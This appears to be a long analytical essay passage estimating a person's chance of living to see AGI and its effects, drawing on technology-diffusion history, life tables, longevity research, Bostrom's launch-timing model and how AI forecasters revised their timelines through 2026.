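
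*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. A worker born in 1840 could therefore see real wages more than double by the age of 60, but one who was 30 in 1780 would have had to live past 90 to see much of the improvement.

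Allen argues that owners took most of the early gains as profit and invested them in more machinery, which eventually raised wages. Crafts thinks the early gains were smaller. He estimates that output per worker had grown by only about 16 per cent by 1820, and that steam power did little for the economy until after 1830. The wage figures are also disputed. Two other recent estimates of the rise between 1780 and 1840 are 35 and 46.5 per cent, but even the highest estimate amounts to well under 1 per cent a year.

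Industry may have helped workers even though their wages grew slowly. Britain's population was growing much faster than before, and Crafts calculates that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. If so, many workers lived through a large benefit without seeing it, because it kept their wages from falling.

### How long do countries take to adopt an invention?

Britain and the United States were usually among the first to adopt new technology, so most of the world waited longer. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies over two centuries, and finds an average lag of 45 years after invention. At that average, someone aged 30 when a technology was invented would have been 75 when their country adopted it.

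They inferred most of these dates from the shape of each country's growth in use. Growth tends to be steep at first and then flatten, so a country whose curve is still steep when another's has levelled off probably started later. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, this method produced implausible results for 394 of 1,278 estimates. Some countries appeared to adopt a technology more than ten years before its invention. The draft bases its results on the 836 estimates that were both plausible and precise. Their median lag is 35 years, but a few very long waits pull the average up to 47.

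These lags end when a country starts to use a technology, which can be long before most of its people do. In that respect, 45 years is too short an estimate of how long daily life takes to change. But it is probably too long for new technology. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, for every ten years later a technology was invented, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster. This acceleration began long before computers, although Comin and Hobijn point out that it can't continue forever.

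*How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, repeats the exercise with newer technologies. It covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and gives an average lag of 41 years.

| Invention | Later stage | Age by then of someone who was 30 at the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Water frame and Watt's steam engine, 1769 | British wages start to keep up with output, about 1840 | 101 |
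| First American steamboat patent, 1788 | American merchant shipping adopts steam, 1813 | 55 |
| Edison's light bulb, 1879 | Half of American homes have electric light, 1920s | 71 to 80 |
| Electric motor in a factory, 1883 | Motors make up 78% of American factory drive, 1929 | 76 |
| Internet | Half the countries in the sample adopt it, in under 15 years | Under 45 |

### Will AI spread faster?

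People who agree about when AI will be able to do most work can still disagree by decades about when it will change most lives. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will limit how fast the transformation happens. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier said that transformative effects would take decades. They treat better AI methods, useful products and their adoption as separate steps with separate timescales. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that before a new ability has an economic effect, firms have to build products, reorganise work around them and satisfy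 regulators, among other things.

In medicine, for example, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulation or different rules could shorten the testing, so they see the delay as partly something governments can choose to reduce.

Scott Alexander expects a shorter wait. His June 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this gap is under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it is under ten. He compares AI with the personal computer, which he estimates took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. He writes that AI has so far spread faster than the PC on nearly every measure.

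He also argues that capable AI could speed up its own spread. A firm that bought computers needed technicians, security experts and specialist software, and had to train its staff. AI that can do most knowledge work could do all of this itself, starting the day after the firm signed a contract. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap, though he notes that it has delayed even Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, by only about five years.

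In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years of their writing, and to become capable enough to get around the obstacles that slowed earlier inventions. The history of electricity can't settle whether they are right, because electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them.

The argument is strongest for office work, where firms already own the computers and AI could plan much of the reorganisation. It is weaker where results take a fixed time to appear. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes five years, however clever the researcher, unless regulators accept other evidence. Someone hoping for a new medicine should therefore allow for a longer lag than someone wondering whether AI will take over accounting.

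AI Impacts' survey dates of 2047 and 2116 can't settle the dispute either, because both are about feasibility, not adoption.

### How fast is AI spreading now?

Americans have taken up AI quickly. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that the share of workers using generative AI in their jobs rose from 33 to 41 per cent between August 2024 and November 2025, and that the share of adults using it outside work rose from 36 to 50 per cent.

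Estimates for businesses vary much more, mainly because surveys count different firms. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers about AI use every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share of all businesses using AI rising from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. If the share kept rising at that speed, half of American businesses would use AI by about the end of 2029. Most businesses are small, though, and large ones are more likely to use AI. A chart of the same survey in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 staff use it.

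A firm can count as using AI even if it uses it in only a small part of the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a more detailed Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57 per cent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had been through its training programme for small businesses. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully built it into their core operations. These owners are not typical of small businesses, so the 15 per cent figure is more informative than the 86 per cent.

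So far, most firms report little effect from AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 per cent used AI, yet nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

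This resembles what happened in the factories that had bought a motor but kept their shafts. It is weaker evidence about how quickly AGI would spread, because the executives were judging three years of much weaker systems, which couldn't have managed their own introduction. The surveys do show that for many firms, access to AI is no longer the main delay, and reorganising the work takes longer.

### What a lag does to the odds

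To include a lag in a lifetime probability, we calculate the chance that the person will still be alive that many years after the technology arrives. The next table does this with the expert panel's AGI dates and the American life table from the earlier calculation. A lag of five years falls between Alexander's three and ten, 20 years matches the personal computer, and 45 years is Comin and Hobijn's average.

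| Lag after AGI arrives | Age 30 now | Age 60 now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 38% |
| 5 years | 61% | 30% |
| 20 years | 47% | 10% |
| 45 years | 14% | Under 0.1% |

A five-year lag lowers the 30-year-old's chance by only about four percentage points, but it cuts the 60-year-old's chance by a fifth. With a 20-year lag, the 30-year-old goes from probably living through the effects to probably missing them, and the 60-year-old keeps about a quarter of the original chance. With a 45-year lag, the 60-year-old would have to live to at least 105 to see the effects.

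Multiplying two probabilities gives these figures quickly. With a 20-year lag, a 60-year-old's chance of seeing the effects is their chance of reaching 80 times an 80-year-old's chance with no lag. About two thirds of American 60-year-olds reach 80, and the 80-year-old's chance was 14.7 per cent, which gives roughly 10 per cent. The same method works for any age and any lag.

Nobody knows the lag in advance, so averaging over several possible lags is better than picking one. Someone who thought lags of 5 and 20 years equally likely would give the 30-year-old a 54 per cent chance and the 60-year-old a 20 per cent chance.

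The earlier a technology arrives, the more likely people are to survive the lag between its arrival and its effects. With Alexander's AGI dates and no arrivals counted after 2045, a 60-year-old had a 69 per cent chance of living to see AGI. Adding ten years, the middle of his range for the diffusion gap, lowers that chance to about 55 per cent. For a 30-year-old, the same ten years lower it by only about two points, from 74 to 72 per cent.

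### Two people of the same age

The lag also depends on where someone lives. Comin and Hobijn estimate in a 2008 draft that merchant shipping adopted steam and motor power in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. An American who was 30 at the time of the 1788 patent could have seen the change at 55, while a Nigerian of the same age would have died generations before it reached Nigeria.

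Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries now start using new technologies far sooner after rich ones than they used to, but that the gap in how widely they use them has grown. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* puts average use in developing economies at about half the level in advanced ones. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito estimate that the gap between countries' levels of use closes by about 4 per cent a year for a typical technology. At that rate, half the gap closes in 17 years, although gaps for technologies developed since 1925 have closed faster.

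Suppose AGI changes daily life five years after it arrives in one country and 20 years after it arrives in another. At American death rates, a 30-year-old in the first country has a 61 per cent chance of living through the change, and a 30-year-old in the second has a 47 per cent chance. People in countries that adopt technology late also tend to die younger. At the world's average death rates, the second person's chance falls to about 43 per cent.

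## Could the technology change how long people live?

The lifetime formula assumes that arrival and lifespan are independent, but the science that leads to AGI might cure diseases before AGI arrives, and AGI itself might lengthen lives or end them. The formula can account for this by replacing the person's ordinary chance of being alive in each year with their chance of being alive in that year if the technology arrives then.

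Medical progress before AGI arrives raises a person's chance of living to see it. A war or pandemic lowers that chance, but whether to deduct for this separately depends on the forecast. The expert panel's 20 per cent chance of no AGI this century should already include wars that permanently end the research. Alexander's dates assume no catastrophe, so they need a deduction. On those dates, a 60-year-old has a 69 per cent chance of seeing AGI. A 5 per cent chance that a catastrophe kills the person or permanently stops the research before AGI would have arrived would lower that to about 66 per cent.

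A catastrophe caused by AGI would come after AGI arrived, so it would lower a person's chance of surviving AGI but not their chance of living to see it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20 per cent chance that AI turns out catastrophic. If such a catastrophe killed everyone soon after AGI arrived, a 60-year-old would still have a 37.5 per cent chance of seeing AGI on the panel's dates, but only a 30 per cent chance of seeing it and surviving.

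### A 60-year-old with falling death rates

The American life table used earlier holds death rates constant at their 2024 level. If the death rate at every age instead fell by 1 per cent a year from 2027, today's 60-year-old would have a risk of dying at 70 about 10 per cent lower than a 70-year-old's is now. If rates fell by 3 per cent a year, the risk would be about 26 per cent lower. The table below uses the panel's AGI dates and a smoothed version of the life table, so the new figures are approximate.

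| Yearly fall in death rates | Reaches 80 | Reaches 90 | Reaches 100 | Average years left | Lives to see AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 29% | 3% | 23.5 | 37.5% |
| 1% | 69% | 36% | 7% | 25 | 40% |
| 3% | 75% | 51% | 23% | 30 | 45% |

The 1 per cent row is close to what British official projections assume, and the increase there is only about two percentage points. Even in the 3 per cent row, where the person lives six years longer on average, the increase is only seven percentage points.

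Fewer than two of those seven points come from the possibility that AGI arrives by 2050, because death rates won't have had long to fall by then. The 60-year-old would therefore gain less than two points if death rates fell by 3 per cent a year only in cases where AGI arrives by 2050, which could happen if a general speeding-up of science brought both better medicine and early AGI. On Alexander's much earlier dates, with nothing counted after 2045, the same 3 per cent fall raises the 60-year-old's chance only from 69 to 70 per cent.

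### Escape velocity

Some researchers expect much faster progress. The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey argues that medicine could reach "escape velocity", now usually called longevity escape velocity, at which treatments add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) defines it in terms of death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If the death rate at every age fell by about 10 per cent a year, a person's risk would stay roughly the same as they got older.

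If that had begun in 2027 and continued, our 60-year-old's chance of living to see AGI would be about two thirds, close to the 71 per cent that a 20-year-old has at today's death rates.

De Grey divides the damage that builds up in an ageing body into seven kinds and proposes repairing each, not just slowing it. The first treatments wouldn't have to cure ageing completely. If they lengthened healthy life by 30 per cent, people would gain about 20 years, during which researchers could develop a second set. Anyone young enough to benefit from the first set would have a good chance of living to receive the second, and so on. He concludes that the first person to reach 1,000 will probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

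He was much less definite about when this would start. In 2004 he thought effective treatments for people were probably at least 25 years away and could be 100. He also thought that, with perhaps $100 million a year, there was a high probability that researchers could triple the remaining lifespan of mice already two thirds of the way through a normal life within ten years. They hadn't done so by 2014, although the forecast depended on that funding.

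Ray Kurzweil, whose computing predictions had mixed results, expects longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is optimistic for a different reason. *Full speed ahead!* (Häggström, 2026) describes his vision of AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center" that could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. If so, most of the work on ageing would come after AGI, and biologists wouldn't need to be close to understanding it today.

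For the same reason, Amodei's argument is little reason to raise anyone's estimated chance of living until AGI arrives. It does imply that more people would survive the diffusion lag that follows. With a 20-year lag, a 60-year-old had a 10 per cent chance of living to see AGI's wider effects. If AGI quickly cut death rates, that chance could rise towards 37.5 per cent, but no higher, because the person must first live until AGI arrives.

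### Slowing gains in the longest-lived countries

Life expectancy is far from escape velocity. For most of the twentieth century, it rose by about three years a decade in rich countries. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that the rise has slowed everywhere in the sample except South Korea and Hong Kong. According to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, the longest-lived populations have gained an average of six and a half years since 1990.

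Olshansky's team also estimated how many of today's newborns will reach 100. The averages and ceilings below come from *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* and *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension* (2024).

| Newborns expected to reach 100 | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Average of the populations studied | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Hong Kong, the highest | 12.8% | 4.4% |
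| Likely ceiling unless medicine slows ageing | 15% | 5% |

The ceiling works out at about 10 per cent for men and women combined, or about 11 per cent of people who have already reached 60. The 1 per cent scenario stays below it, with 7 per cent of 60-year-olds reaching 100, but the 3 per cent scenario exceeds it, with 23 per cent. So if Olshansky is right, ordinary medical progress can add perhaps two or three percentage points to a 60-year-old's chance of seeing AGI, and anything more would require a treatment for ageing itself.

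José Andrade and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They used six forecasting methods on 23 rich countries and found that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 will live to 100 on average. One of them, Héctor Pifarré i Arolas, says in La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely* that life expectancy would not return to its old pace of growth even if adult survival improved twice as fast as they predict. Much of the earlier rise came from preventing deaths among infants and children, which are now rare in rich countries.

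But slower progress doesn't prove that people are close to a biological limit. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied 450 regions of Western Europe. In the 10% of regions where lives were shortest, men's life expectancy rose by 129 days a year in the 1990s but only 59 in the 2010s. In the 10% where lives were longest, the gain fell much less, from 90 days to 77. If a biological limit were the main cause, the leading regions should have slowed the most. Bonnet and colleagues instead link the slowdown to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, well below any plausible limit. Still, 77 days a year is only about a fifth of the 365 that escape velocity would require.

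De Grey accepts Olshansky's data but objects to the paper's title, which calls radical life extension this century implausible. He thinks the data show that lives won't get much longer without a breakthrough against ageing, but not whether one will come. Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on slowing ageing. The two therefore disagree mainly about the chance of a breakthrough, which can't be settled using thirty years of death rates recorded without one.

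### A bet on reaching 150

In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky disagreed, and they each put $150 into an investment fund. Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150* quotes a report that they doubled their stakes in 2016, to a total of $600. Austad's side wins if somebody born before 2001 reaches 150, so the bet runs until 2150. By then the fund could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the winner's descendants.

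The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122. About half of the people who reach 110 die within a year, so at present death rates, a 110-year-old's chance of reaching 150 is about one in a trillion, the same as winning 40 coin tosses in a row. Austad agrees that reaching 150 will take a breakthrough, probably by the middle of this century, and says Olshansky's 2024 paper doesn't affect the bet. But he needs only one survivor out of some six billion people, so he could win even if nearly everyone born before 2001 died at an ordinary age. His confidence therefore doesn't indicate how long a particular reader will live.

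Most of the encouraging evidence comes from laboratory animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes how silencing one gene nearly doubled the lifespan of worms. Results in people have been far smaller. In the DO-HEALTH trial, published in 2025, older people who took omega-3 supplements for three years aged about three months less than others, judging by chemical marks on their DNA. In the PEARL trial, published the same year, people took low doses of rapamycin, a drug that extends the lives of mice. After 48 weeks, the drug had not significantly reduced the fat around their organs, which was the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained lean tissue.

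Neither trial measured how long people lived. Measuring that could take decades, so researchers use substitutes such as DNA marks. Nobody yet knows whether a drug that improves these substitutes will also delay death.

### The best date for people now alive

If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could end ageing but might also kill everyone, people have a reason to care when it arrives as well as whether they live to see it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out the best launch date for people now alive, ignoring the interests of anyone not yet born. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

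Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching today rather than never therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance of failure. The answer is any risk below about 97 per cent. A launch with a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone would still leave people with an average of 70 years, because 5 per cent of 1,400 is 70.

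Bostrom's headline figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would defeat ageing should therefore accept much less risk than the headline figure.

People could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best wait, in years, is

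wait = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk (0.105 if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year). The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400), and ln is the natural logarithm. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

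People should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, this threshold is 18.6 per cent. After that, another year's delay loses more to ordinary deaths than it gains in safety. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years.

Bostrom points out that old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch, but he doesn't calculate dates by age. The formula can give those dates if we replace his 40 years with the world's average remaining years of life at each age, and again assume that the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

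| Age now | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 3.6 years | 12.3 years | 16.8 years |
| 40 | 19% | 5 months | 9.1 years | 13.6 years |
| 60 | 30% | None | 4.9 years | 9.3 years |
| 80 | 52% | None | None | 4.0 years |

The gap between young and old is probably wider than the table shows. The formula assumes that a person's risk of dying stays the same every year, which for a 20-year-old with 57 years left means 1.7 per cent. Their actual risk over the next year is closer to 0.1 per cent, so they lose much less by waiting than the formula implies.

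Bostrom's results also depend on how quickly safety improves. If it never improves, waiting is pointless, and in the basic model it is best to launch immediately even at a 95 per cent risk. But if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, then at a 50 per cent risk with no safety progress, it is best never to launch. Launching immediately becomes best again if life after the launch is twice as good as life now. Bostrom regards his broad conclusion as robust, and it is for low risks, but at high risks these assumptions can reverse it.

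In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to less careful developers or by turning into a permanent ban.

Medical progress from other sources would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most of them would still be alive. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around the time of AGI is more likely to be a rise than a fall, because new medicines need long trials, while nearly finished AGI could help people make biological weapons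 or push countries into war.

### Consent, and people not yet born

Critics mostly object to what Bostrom leaves out. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that ordinary people want more than a long and pleasant life, and that they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another reader argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality.

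Bostrom replies that he endorses this way of valuing the future only as one part of a sensible view. He adds that concern for family can favor an earlier date as well as a later one, since people with elderly parents have a reason to want the technology sooner. That answers part of Kulveit's objection, but the model doesn't account for a grandparent's wish that the family continue after everyone now alive has died, because that wish isn't about which date would be better for a living relative.

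Häggström's main complaint is about consent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. The model can't settle who may take that risk on other people's behalf, because it only compares average lifespans. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, launching would count as better even if it killed 97 people in every 100 and let the other three live 1,400 years each, because their total of 4,200 years is more than the 4,000 that all 100 would otherwise have had.

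Counting people not yet born greatly changes the best date for superintelligence to arrive. Someone who would be born in 2150 loses nothing if it arrives in 2060 instead of 2030, but will never be born if it kills everyone first. Binder had already found, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), that people who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should.

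We can add future people to Bostrom's formula by assuming that they benefit if humanity avoids catastrophe, whatever the launch date. In his case of a 20 per cent starting risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is eight months without them. It grows to about seven years if securing the lives of everyone still to come is worth as much as giving 1,400 years to everyone now alive. If it is worth ten times as much, the best wait is about 28 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. At today's world death rates, most people who are now 60 would be dead by then.

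## How should the evidence be combined and revised?

For a 60-year-old American, the expert panel's dates give a 38 per cent chance of living to see AGI, Scott Alexander's give at least 69 per cent, and Davidson's base rate, with a 1 in 300 chance in the first year, gives about 6 per cent. Anyone who wants a single figure has to combine them.

Before doing that, a reader should check that the forecasts describe the same event. Alexander's looser definition may explain part of the gap between 38 and 69, so someone who cares about affordable AGI should move Alexander's dates somewhat later.

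Once the event is defined, a forecaster should start from the base rate and move away from it as far as surveys and trends justify, counting each piece of evidence only once. The panelists answered in April and May 2026, so they already knew about the progress of 2025 but not about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who starts from the dates they predicted should adjust only for what has happened since they answered.

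The next step is to leave some probability for "never" and some for being wrong about the method. Both forecasts already allow for "never", but they could rest on the same misreading of current AI. If they do, the base rate is a reasonable fallback, and the last column below gives the base rate a weight of one fifth. The survival curve is applied last, and the figures below already include it.

| Age now | Panel's dates | Alexander's dates, nothing after 2045 | Average of the two | With one fifth on the base rate |
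|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 75% | 73% | 61% |
| 40 | 58% | 74% | 66% | 54% |
| 60 | 38% | 69% | 53% | 44% |
| 80 | 15% | 50% | 32% | 26% |

The base rate's weight of one fifth is a judgement. A weight of one half would lower the 60-year-old's chance from 44 per cent to 30.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

The table averages probabilities, but some forecasters average odds instead. For the 80-year-old, a probability of 14.7 per cent equals odds of 0.172 to 1, and 50.2 per cent equals odds of 1.008 to 1. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives 0.417 to 1, or 29 per cent. Averaging the probabilities gave 32 per cent, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

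The choice of averaging method matters a great deal when one source is nearly certain. If one forecaster gives 45 per cent and another gives 0.4 per cent, the average of their probabilities is 23 per cent, but the geometric mean of their odds gives only about 5 per cent.

If you think one of the two forecasters is right but can't tell which, averaging their probabilities is correct, because the chance is equally likely to be 45 per cent or 0.4 per cent. Averaging odds gives more influence to whichever forecaster is closer to certainty. That makes sense if the confident forecaster knows something the other doesn't, but is dangerous if the confidence comes from the method. A single forecast of exactly zero would make the combined odds zero, regardless of the other forecasts.

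### Ten steps to 0.4 per cent

The 0.4 per cent is a real forecast from an entry in Open Philanthropy's essay contest about the chance of AGI by 2043. The judges put that chance at between about 10 and 45 per cent. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten things that would all have to happen, estimates the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplies the estimates.

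| Step | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% |
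| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Running costs lower the estimated probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their best guess of AGI's computing needs on the human brain, but allowed that AGI could need 10,000 times more or 10,000 times less. They estimated that hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected it to improve at most about a hundredfold within 15 years. AGI would therefore be too expensive unless it needs much less computing than a brain.

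"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, and it discusses two ways this can mislead. The first is overlooking other routes to the same result. The paper argues that its steps are generic and assume little about the technology beyond ordinary chips made in large factories. The second is estimating each step as though the earlier ones hadn't happened. The paper argues that its estimates already assume a world on the way to AGI, which would build chip factories and power plants far faster than we do today but would also face a higher risk of war and regulation.

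Conditional probabilities allow for steps that succeed or fail together, if the forecaster gets them right. But people find it hard to imagine a world in which four difficult things have already happened, and their estimates tend to stay close to what they expect of the world they know. Small errors in the same direction then compound. Doubling the odds of every step, so that 60 per cent becomes 75 and 90 becomes 95, raises the final probability from 0.4 to 3.3 per cent.

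An AI system could also make later steps easier or unnecessary. If it could do research, it might help design better chips, robots and training methods, so success with the algorithms would make several other steps more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would speed up hardware much, because chips are already close to known physical limits on energy efficiency. Those limits are a reason to doubt that the cost of computing will fall rapidly, but a much weaker reason to expect that better algorithms will still need as much computing.

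Some of the steps also apply only because they were estimating the chance of AGI that does physical as well as mental work, cheaply and on a large scale. Most readers have a less demanding event in mind. Without the steps for running costs, robots and chip production, their own figures give about 9 per cent. So a reader who only wants to know whether AGI will exist by 2043, at any price, should not use the 0.4 per cent estimate.

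Multiplication can mislead in the opposite direction too. Suppose five approaches to AGI each have a 70 per cent chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is only 17 per cent, which makes AGI look very likely. But whatever defeats one approach may defeat the others. Multiplying a long list of steps is most useful for finding the step that matters most, and a forecaster who also wants a probability should allow for the chance that the list as a whole is mistaken. Someone who gave Allyn-Feuer and Sanders an 80 per cent chance of being right, and accepted the most optimistic judge's 45 per cent if they were wrong, would estimate about 9 per cent.

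### A year in which nothing happens

A year without AGI should move a forecast later, but usually not by much. If the panel's probabilities are spread evenly over the years between its dates, AGI has about a 1.5 per cent chance of arriving in 2027. If it doesn't arrive that year, the chance of arrival by the end of 2039 falls from 20 to just under 19 per cent, and the overall median moves about seven months later. A 60-year-old American who survives the year then has a 37 per cent chance of living to see AGI, down from 37.5 per cent at the start of the year.

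The same quiet year would push back Alexander's forecast much further, because it gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the median moves from the end of 2034 to the middle of 2040. Forecasters who expect something soon should revise their forecasts more when it doesn't arrive.

This is consistent with a basic rule of forecasting, that you shouldn't be able to predict which way your own probabilities will move on average. If you expect to think next year that something has a 50 per cent chance, and you have no reason to distrust your future self, you should say 50 per cent now. The rule still holds here because a small, likely fall balances a large, unlikely rise. On the panel's dates, there is a 98.5 per cent chance that the probability of AGI by 2039 drops by a little over one point during 2027, and a 1.5 per cent chance that it jumps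 to 100 per cent. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes still average 20 per cent.

The rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates, which can move later for years even if nobody has made a mistake. It also assumes that the forecaster had the right model. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure of a model. Under the model, a certain surprise has a 4 per cent chance of happening, and the forecaster thinks it would have a 20 per cent chance if the model were wrong. If the surprise happens, the chance that the model is wrong rises from 10 to 36 per cent. A single piece of news can therefore change a forecast far more than several uneventful years.

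### How named forecasters have changed their minds

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the forecasts of 15 people and groups who had published at least two dates for roughly the same event, when machines can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Dario Amodei and the forecasters on Metaculus were among those who moved later, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved earlier.

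When fifteen forecasters revise their forecasts in the same direction, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same news and often read one another. The chart also stretches some of their definitions to make the forecasts comparable.

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which publishes its revisions in detail. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

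The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given an even chance of it before 2029 as recently as August. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Even at 35 per cent, an 80-year-old American would have about a one in three chance of seeing it during 2027 alone, more than twice the lifetime chance based on the panel's dates.

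All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a lifetime probability based on them has to be lowered to allow for a possible slowdown, as it was with Alexander's.

Their main reason was a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI caused most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution at 1.7 times the historical pace. Even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. They looked for the error in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

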